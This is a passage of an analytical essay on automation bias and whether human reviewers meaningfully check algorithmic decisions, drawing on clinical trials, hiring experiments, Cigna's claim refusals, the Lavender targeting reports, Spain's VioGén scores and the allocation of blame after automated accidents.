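Most of the recent work is in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis, which found that faulty decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgment 26 per cent more likely. Some later experiments found much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often, but the radiologists could see each image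 and judge it for themselves.

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those who received unaltered recommendations.

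The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than being misled. But the scores average all six cases, and the researchers altered only three, so the doctors probably did worse on those three than the average suggests.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could tell the two effects apart because they recorded each doctor's answer before showing any advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering, they saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers used the model's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

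The advice raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. It led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. In the 25 where the doctor thought that none of the sources supported the model's answer, she kept her own 23 times. In the 23 where she thought that at least one did, she kept her own only 8 times.

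These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the sources at random. A doctor whom the model had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result counts against the hope that careful reading is a sufficient safeguard. These doctors looked at the evidence before they gave up a correct answer, so they weren't rubber-stamping, but the system had chosen that evidence.

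### Agreement without deference

People can also agree with a wrong machine because they would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on screen and the rest with the assistant running in the background, hidden from the doctors.

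When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8 per cent of those where they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real effect. (The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.) If the cases the program gets wrong are also difficult for the reviewer, she will miss many of its errors even if she never defers to it.

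Some researchers doubt that automation bias is common among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Where experts on familiar tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

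This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to judges. But the radiologists were experts reading mammograms, and the doctors in Pakistan were diagnosing patients, though only on paper. Expertise seems to reduce the problem without removing it. It may protect applicants less in a benefits office, where officers aren't necessarily experts in the medical conditions they assess.

People also reject good advice. In a small study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, rejected about one in six correct recommendations and accepted half of the incorrect ones. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300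 assessments. In those cases, their final diagnosis was correct 95.9 per cent of the time when they accepted its advice, but only 31.7 per cent of the time when they rejected it. With a program that accurate, an override is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, so pressing staff to override more often could make an agency's decisions worse.

### The human and the machine together

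A defender of the religious demand might hope that an officer with a program would do better than either alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested that hope with 70 American doctors, using difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them. Doctors scored 75 per cent with conventional resources such as medical databases. With the AI, they scored 85 per cent if they saw its opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it.

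The doctors did better with the AI than without it, but not better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two earlier trials by Goh and colleagues with a similar pattern. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

If doctors add nothing to a system's accuracy, the human decision is harder to defend as the more accurate one, though the argument from conscience is unaffected. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge would then have to justify it by what doctors owe the patient. But written cases leave out much of what doctors do, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or hiding something, so a doctor may add more at the bedside than in a trial.

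### Reviewers with preferences of their own

A reviewer can also fail by following the system when it agrees with her prejudices and overruling it when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. The largest recent test of human oversight and discrimination is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had performed.

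One group worked without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, even though the professionals knew about the risk.

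However, when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The advice still shifted their choices enough to disadvantage women.

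The paper also concludes that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicants they preferred. In its own analysis, however, personal preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the AI didn't increase the effect of prejudice. The experiment also paid the professionals for picking strong performers, not for being fair, and an employer who rewarded fairness might get different results. Yet real employers may not reward it either. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

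### What reduces the errors

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the system explain its advice, but this has worked poorly. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also covers a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The doctors who trusted a wrong answer because of its sources were similarly misled.

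Training has worked somewhat better. In a second flight experiment, Skitka taught some students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced problems. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training. All of them were trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

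The same flight experiment tested some simpler remedies. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Adding a second crew member made no difference either. That is discouraging for the European rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. However, the rule requires them to confirm it separately, while the students worked side by side and may have relied on each other.

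Telling people that they will have to answer for their performance may not help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is about the closest the experiments come to testing conscience. It is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the results suggest that an agency can't create this attitude by adding accountability to a job description.

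Having reviewers decide before they see the advice is meant to protect against bad advice. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between doctors who gave their opinion first and doctors who saw the AI's first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points. However, the trial contained no planted errors, so it may not show how well deciding first protects against them. Chanda and colleagues had every doctor decide first, and the doctors still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. The benefits agency could have its officers record a provisional decision, but it couldn't assume that they would keep to it when they were right.

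Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but the evidence on them is mixed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to sort invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI always misclassified one type of sample. In the first experiment, students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 per cent of those samples. The figure was 20 per cent among students who had read that the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and 13 per cent among those who had read that it was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

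The third experiment compared giving participants a general warning that AI can make mistakes with giving them none, and added a group that never had an AI. No group had an AI in the second phase. The table gives the share of errors on the samples the AI always got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Never had an AI | 4% | 6% |
| Had an AI in the first phase, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
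| Had an AI in the first phase, without a warning | 35% | 24% |

The warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. It seems to have helped afterwards, when people who hadn't been warned kept making the AI's mistake. The task was so easy that people rarely made mistakes on their own. More than 80 per cent of those who used the AI reported noticing its errors, so many of them evidently knew it was fallible and followed it anyway.

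People may learn more from seeing a system fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers built trust with ten correct suggestions, and an ordinary week with a good program could do the same for a claims officer. An agency could instead show new officers some of the program's worst mistakes. Vicente and Matute point out that a bad first impression has made people more cautious in some studies, but it can also put them off using a good system.

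### When a reviewer has something to check

None of these remedies makes reviewers reliable in every task, so it matters what they can check in each one. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer has independent grounds for a decision if she can compare the output with evidence that the system neither produced nor selected.

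The claims officer often has independent grounds for judging the program's recommendation. If it recommends ending a man's care because he can dress himself, she can read his doctor's letter, call the doctor or send someone to visit. She doesn't have to understand the software. Independent evidence isn't enough by itself, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the aid. But without it, even a determined officer has little with which to check the recommendation. The lieutenant has four seconds to confirm a target and no source of information besides the system.

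Forecasts are harder to review. A judge can check whether a risk score counts a conviction that belongs to someone else, but she cannot look up whether the prisoner will reoffend. If she keeps him in prison, she will never find out whether he would have reoffended if released. Even when outcomes become known, people may not learn much from them. The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

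The argument from mercy still applies in such cases, since it doesn't require the judge to find an error in the forecast. But a legislature that presents her as a safeguard against bad forecasts is promising protection she mostly can't provide.

Asylum and child-protection cases contain both kinds of question. A caseworker can check whether a town was under attack on the date an applicant gives, or whether a child's bruises have a medical explanation, but not a score for how likely the applicant is to face persecution or the child to suffer harm next year. None of the experiments described here tested caseworkers in either field, so any rule for them rests on analogy. The analogy supports letting a program find and organise evidence that the caseworker can verify, but withholding its forecasts until someone has shown that caseworkers can tell good forecasts from bad ones.

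## What workload does to the human decision

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of more than twelve minutes per case. Officials with a queue of cases often have far less. For an American insurer, the Israeli military and the Spanish police, journalists and researchers have published figures on how long reviewers spend or how often they agree with the system. Each institution has defended its practice, and each figure needs some qualification.

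### Cigna's batches of refusals

Many American states already have a rule close to the religious demand, that a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, carried out these reviews. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test they had received. If it wasn't, the claim joined a batch of proposed refusals, and a doctor signed the batch without opening any patient's file. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and refused more than 300,000 this way over two months in 2022, including 121,000 refused by one doctor.

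At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of doctors' time. A former Cigna doctor described a faster pace: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that patients have already had the treatment by then. It also said the software only matches codes and doesn't use AI. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), signed by lawyers for both sides of a proposed class action, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other. It said a doctor reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a refusal. That list doesn't include the patient's medical record, so the two sides disagree more about how long doctors spent on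 each claim than about what they reviewed.

A court may eventually settle the figure, but not soon. In August 2026 both sides proposed new deadlines. According to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Formally, Cigna's process resembled the one-sided rule for asylum claims, under which a program may grant claims but only a person may refuse them. Cigna's process gave patients little protection because doctors' time was one of the costs the company wanted to avoid. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay small claims. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year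 and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. On these figures, the refusals saved money only if doctors did not review them in the ordinary way.

More time doesn't guarantee a better decision, though. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, but the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

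Reviewers can come under the same pressure without any software. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who spent nearly 15 years at Cigna reviewing cases that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. She checked them against patients' records and medical studies, and found mistakes such as a file that named a mother as the patient instead of her newborn. Day said that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk dismissal. Threatening a careful reviewer with dismissal for working too slowly gives other reviewers a reason to stop checking.

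### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation of Lavender, an AI system that had reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to the passage quoted by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

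The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than Cigna's average because it is one anonymous person's description of their own habits. The Conversation quotes the source as saying they "would invest 20 seconds for each target". Other officers may have taken more or less time.

The Israel Defense Forces denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. It did not address the 20 seconds. Its account and the source's could both be true, since analysts may not have followed the directives in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

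Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and judged 90 per cent of them correct, after which the army approved extensive use. If one in ten was wrong, checking that the target was male would catch only the cases where Lavender had marked a woman. It would miss every man wrongly marked as a fighter, even if officers had more time for the check.

Officers also told journalists that superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that any such hurried reviews probably resulted from a mix of this pressure, automation bias and fatigue. Outsiders can't easily separate these causes without the army's logs.

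### Spain's risk scores

Police in most of Spain use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer answers 35 questions about the abuse, and the program rates the risk of another attack from negligible to extreme. The rating helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to officials quoted in a New York Times investigation that The Star (2024) reprinted.

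That percentage comes from a 2014 study, according to both *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*. The ministry has revised the questionnaire since then. Eticas also notes that officers can raise a score but never lower it. If that was already the rule in 2014, an officer who thought a score too high had no way to change it, and the study would have counted her as agreeing.

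The Spanish officers also know more about each case than Cigna's doctors did. They interview the woman and supply the answers VioGén uses to calculate her score, so accepting that score may be reasonable. But overwork can make the answers unreliable before VioGén calculates the score. In 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén had rated her risk as low. According to a police report, she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the Times that nobody had interviewed them. A police union says some officers are responsible for more than 100 victims each.

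Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more heavily on the scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Eticas had no data on how this affected women's protection.

The interior ministry says that about 8 per cent of women with a negligible score and 14 per cent of those with a low one have reported further harm. The Times found risk scores for 98 women later killed by a partner or former partner, and 55 of them had been rated negligible or low. The ministry objected that such a count doesn't measure VioGén's accuracy, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. It credits the program with helping to cut repeat attacks from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases. These figures don't measure how many mistakenly low scores an officer with more time would have raised.

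In January 2025 Spain's government announced a new version of its domestic violence system that cannot label a woman as facing no risk, as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported. Police must also enter more information about each victim. That may improve the scores, but unless the police hire more officers, it could also leave them less time for each answer.

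### Why agreement proves little

The 95 per cent acceptance rate for VioGén's scores doesn't by itself prove that the police are rubber-stamping them, because an officer who judged every case perfectly would accept the same share if 95 per cent of the scores were right.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Two officers each review all 1,000 and override 50, so their override rates are the same. One reviews carefully, catching 40 of the errors and mistakenly overturning 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 20 wrong decisions. The other picks the 50 at random. On average he catches 2.5 errors and overturns 47.5 correct recommendations, which leaves 95 wrong decisions.

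To tell them apart, the agency needs to know which recommendations were wrong. It could give a random sample of closed cases to experienced officers who have plenty of time and can't see the program's recommendations. Their answers, though fallible, would let the agency estimate how often the program errs, how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly overturn. The agency could also plant wrong recommendations in the queue and stop them before they affect anyone. Spatola recommends testing whether people still notice failures after repeated exposure to a system, since a reviewer who does well in her first week may not do so in her second year.

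If an update makes the program worse but reviewers still override it at the same rate, they probably aren't responding to its errors. If the rate drops whenever the queue grows, workload is probably affecting their decisions. A reviewer's override rate hardly matters if she never opens the files, as the former Cigna employees described.

Disagreement with the scores in both directions is weaker evidence, but still useful. A judge in Malaga told the BBC that she sometimes grants restraining orders to women with low VioGén scores and sometimes finds no danger despite a high one. She doesn't seem to be rubber-stamping the scores, though this is her own account. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has good answers about how police officers use them.

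The success rate of appeals can overstate how often refusals are wrong. In 2023 the chair of a congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the public programme for older Americans) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval. ProPublica reported that about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that patients didn't appeal were probably wrong less often. These refusals also came from a different process from PxDx, for which Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

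American health insurers have released more data recently, but little of it shows how workload affects reviewers' decisions. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reported that insurers refused between 2 and 25 per cent of requests for advance approval in 2025. An insurer with a high rate might have careless reviewers, strict policies, doctors who request a lot of unnecessary treatment, or a financial motive. *Inside the Company Helping America’s Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments* (Miller, Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) found that EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers, earned more under some contracts when it refused more.

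In November 2026 UnitedHealth, another large insurer, published an internal review that found minor problems in how it develops its medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026) noted in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review had not evaluated how the company applies those policies. A sound policy doesn't help a patient if the person reviewing the claim has no time to check whether the patient meets its criteria.

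Medicare is now testing AI to decide on advance approval for several services. Officials argue that advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, but Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Their complaints don't establish whether a reviewer failed to read a file or read it and made a mistake. Patients who sue insurers face a similar difficulty. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim at all, which a patient can't easily disprove.

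### Three hundred cases in eight hours

In an invented example, a claims officer receives 300 recommendations from a program in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. The program is wrong in 15 cases, or 5 per cent. She catches 30 per cent of those errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct recommendations.

She therefore corrects 4.5 errors and misses 10.5. She also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 285 cases the program got right, which adds 5.7 errors. That makes 16.2 wrong decisions for the day, compared with 15 if the program had decided alone. An inspector who looked only at her override rate of 3.4 per cent, or about ten cases a day, might take it as proof that she was doing her job.

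If each case needs 20 minutes, 300 cases take 100 hours, so the agency would need 12.5 reviewers a day instead of one. Suppose the extra time lets them catch 70 per cent of the errors and reduces their wrongful overrides to 1 per cent. They would miss 4.5 errors and add 2.85, for a total of 7.35. This would halve the agency's errors, and each error avoided would take about 13 hours of review.

The general condition is simple. Let p be the share of the program's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

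c × p > f × (1 − p)

The left side is the share of all cases she corrects, and the right side is the share she makes wrong. Dividing both sides by p shows that c must be more than (1 − p)/p times f. The table applies this to programs of different quality.

| Program's error rate | c must exceed | If she wrongly overturns 2% of correct outputs, she must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × f | More than 18% of errors |
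| 5% | 19 × f | More than 38% of errors |
| 2% | 49 × f | More than 98% of errors |
| 1% | 99 × f | More than 198% of errors, which is impossible |

As the program improves, review becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly. If the program's error rate fell to 1 per cent, even the 12.5 careful reviewers would increase the number of errors from three a day to 3.87. They would miss 0.9 of the program's errors and add 2.97 of their own.

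An agency can partly avoid this result by choosing which cases its officers read. Suppose the program can identify 60 doubtful cases that contain 12 of the 15 errors. The single officer now has eight minutes for each of them. If she catches half of the 12 errors and still overturns 2 per cent of the correct recommendations, the agency makes about 10 errors that day instead of 16.2, without hiring anyone. But the program decides the other 240 cases alone, including three it gets wrong. The religious demand would rule that out wherever those cases include refusals that affect someone's livelihood.

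The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If all 300 recommendations are refusals, the hurried officer restores care to 4.5 people who are entitled to it and awards care to 5.7 who aren't. Her review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful award. Most people would probably think it much worse than that, since a wrongful refusal leaves a disabled man unable to dress, while a wrongful award costs the agency money. Meeting the condition shows only that a review is better than no review. At Lavender's reported error rate of 10 per cent, a reviewer who only checks that the target is male would meet it easily, because she hardly ever spares a real fighter, but she would still let nearly all the wrongful killings go ahead.

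### Responsibility and mercy at 96 seconds

The religious case rests on responsibility and mercy as well as accuracy, so this arithmetic can't refute it. The calculation also counts some acts of mercy as mistakes. If a judge releases a prisoner because she believes he has changed, when the rules and an accurate risk score both support keeping him in jail, her decision raises f.

But responsibility and mercy take time too, and in 96 seconds an officer may not even reach the doctor's letter at the back of the file. Both are reasons to employ 12.5 reviewers instead of one, even when the program is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The agency would then be paying for 100 hours of work a day that made its decisions slightly less accurate. Defenders of the human final decision would have to persuade taxpayers, and the few applicants whom a reviewer wrongly refused, that a hearing from a person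 is worth it.

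## Who takes the blame

A claims officer with 96 seconds per case may let about ten of the program's errors through in a day. Suppose one of these errors ends a disabled man's care, he falls while trying to dress alone, and his family complains. The refusal letter carries the officer's name. The vendor can say that its program only gave advice, and her manager can say that she was free to reject it. Both are right, so the blame falls on her, and she becomes the moral crumple zone.

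### A nuclear plant and an airliner

Elish developed that idea from accidents that the press blamed on a machine's operators. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe on 28 March 1979 accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water in part of the plant. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and the water around the core drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The control room operators misread the alarms as a sign of too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

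Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. A presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" it would have been a minor incident. The operators did make it worse, but they had no instrument that directly showed the level of cooling water, and the tank they relied on instead stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish objects that the coverage focused on the operators' mistakes and mostly left out the decisions that had made those mistakes likely.

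Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then raised the nose until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. The remedy is to lower the nose. But at very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, then started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which discouraged the remedy. Airbus knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Even so, American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

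Elish traces this habit partly to the rules of aviation. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" over it, which closely resembles the religious demand for a human final decision. Regulators also certify the autopilot separately from the pilot. An autopilot that hands over control with the specified warning has worked correctly, whatever happens next. So when a crash results from how the pilot and the autopilot interact, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Calling the benefits program "decision support" has a similar effect, because a wrong recommendation doesn't count as a wrong decision until the claims officer approves it.

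Elish wrote about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and set legal liability aside. In the Air France case, a court has since reached almost the opposite conclusion from the newspapers. A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reported that prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated".

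The ruling shows that blame can move from the operator to the organisation, but it came 17 years after the crash. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, which it earns in a few minutes, and both said they would appeal to France's highest court. The pilots died in the crash, so prosecutors could not have charged them, and nobody knows how the court would have treated a pilot who survived.

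### The test car in Arizona

In the next case the operator survived. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary from the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

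The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They found that Uber had also contributed by assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. They cited as further factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

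Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Elish notes that within days of the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*, reported that a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

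At that hearing the prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash a matter of time. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show, but her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a company phone.

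Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and so bears some of the blame. But people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Elish cites research showing that pilots become less aware of what is happening as automation increases. Uber gave Vasquez that task and relied on her alone to brake in an emergency. The claims officer has a stronger case, because she is paying attention to her job and doing it at the speed her manager requires.

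### A jury that blamed the company too

A Florida jury has since divided the blame differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In August 2025, jurors found the company 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

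A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists an appeal as pending, and in July the Chamber led a coalition urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict.

The jurors left most of the fault with McGee, which seems fair for someone searching the floor of a car at that speed, but they evidently did not blame only the nearest human. The kind of case may also have affected the outcome. Families who sue for damages have good reason to pursue a company that can pay them, whereas a prosecutor may find it easier to convict a driver than a manufacturer. In 2022, California prosecutors charged the driver of another Tesla on Autopilot with manslaughter after a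 crash that killed two people. LAist describes it as probably the first felony case of its kind.

If the disabled man's family sued, they would likewise have little reason to sue only the claims officer, who has little money. An internal disciplinary hearing is more dangerous for her, because the people who run it work for the agency that set her quota.

### How people divide blame in experiments

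Experiments on blame have produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites two experiments on cars driven by a human, a machine or both. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less than the human when both had made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

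In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments about errors in a bank's lending team, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. An employee worked with either an AI or another person, and nothing in the story showed which of the two had made the mistake. Participants imagined being the employee or judged someone else in that position, and rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

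| Experiment | Whose responsibility | Employee paired with an AI | Employee paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Someone else's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296 people) | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
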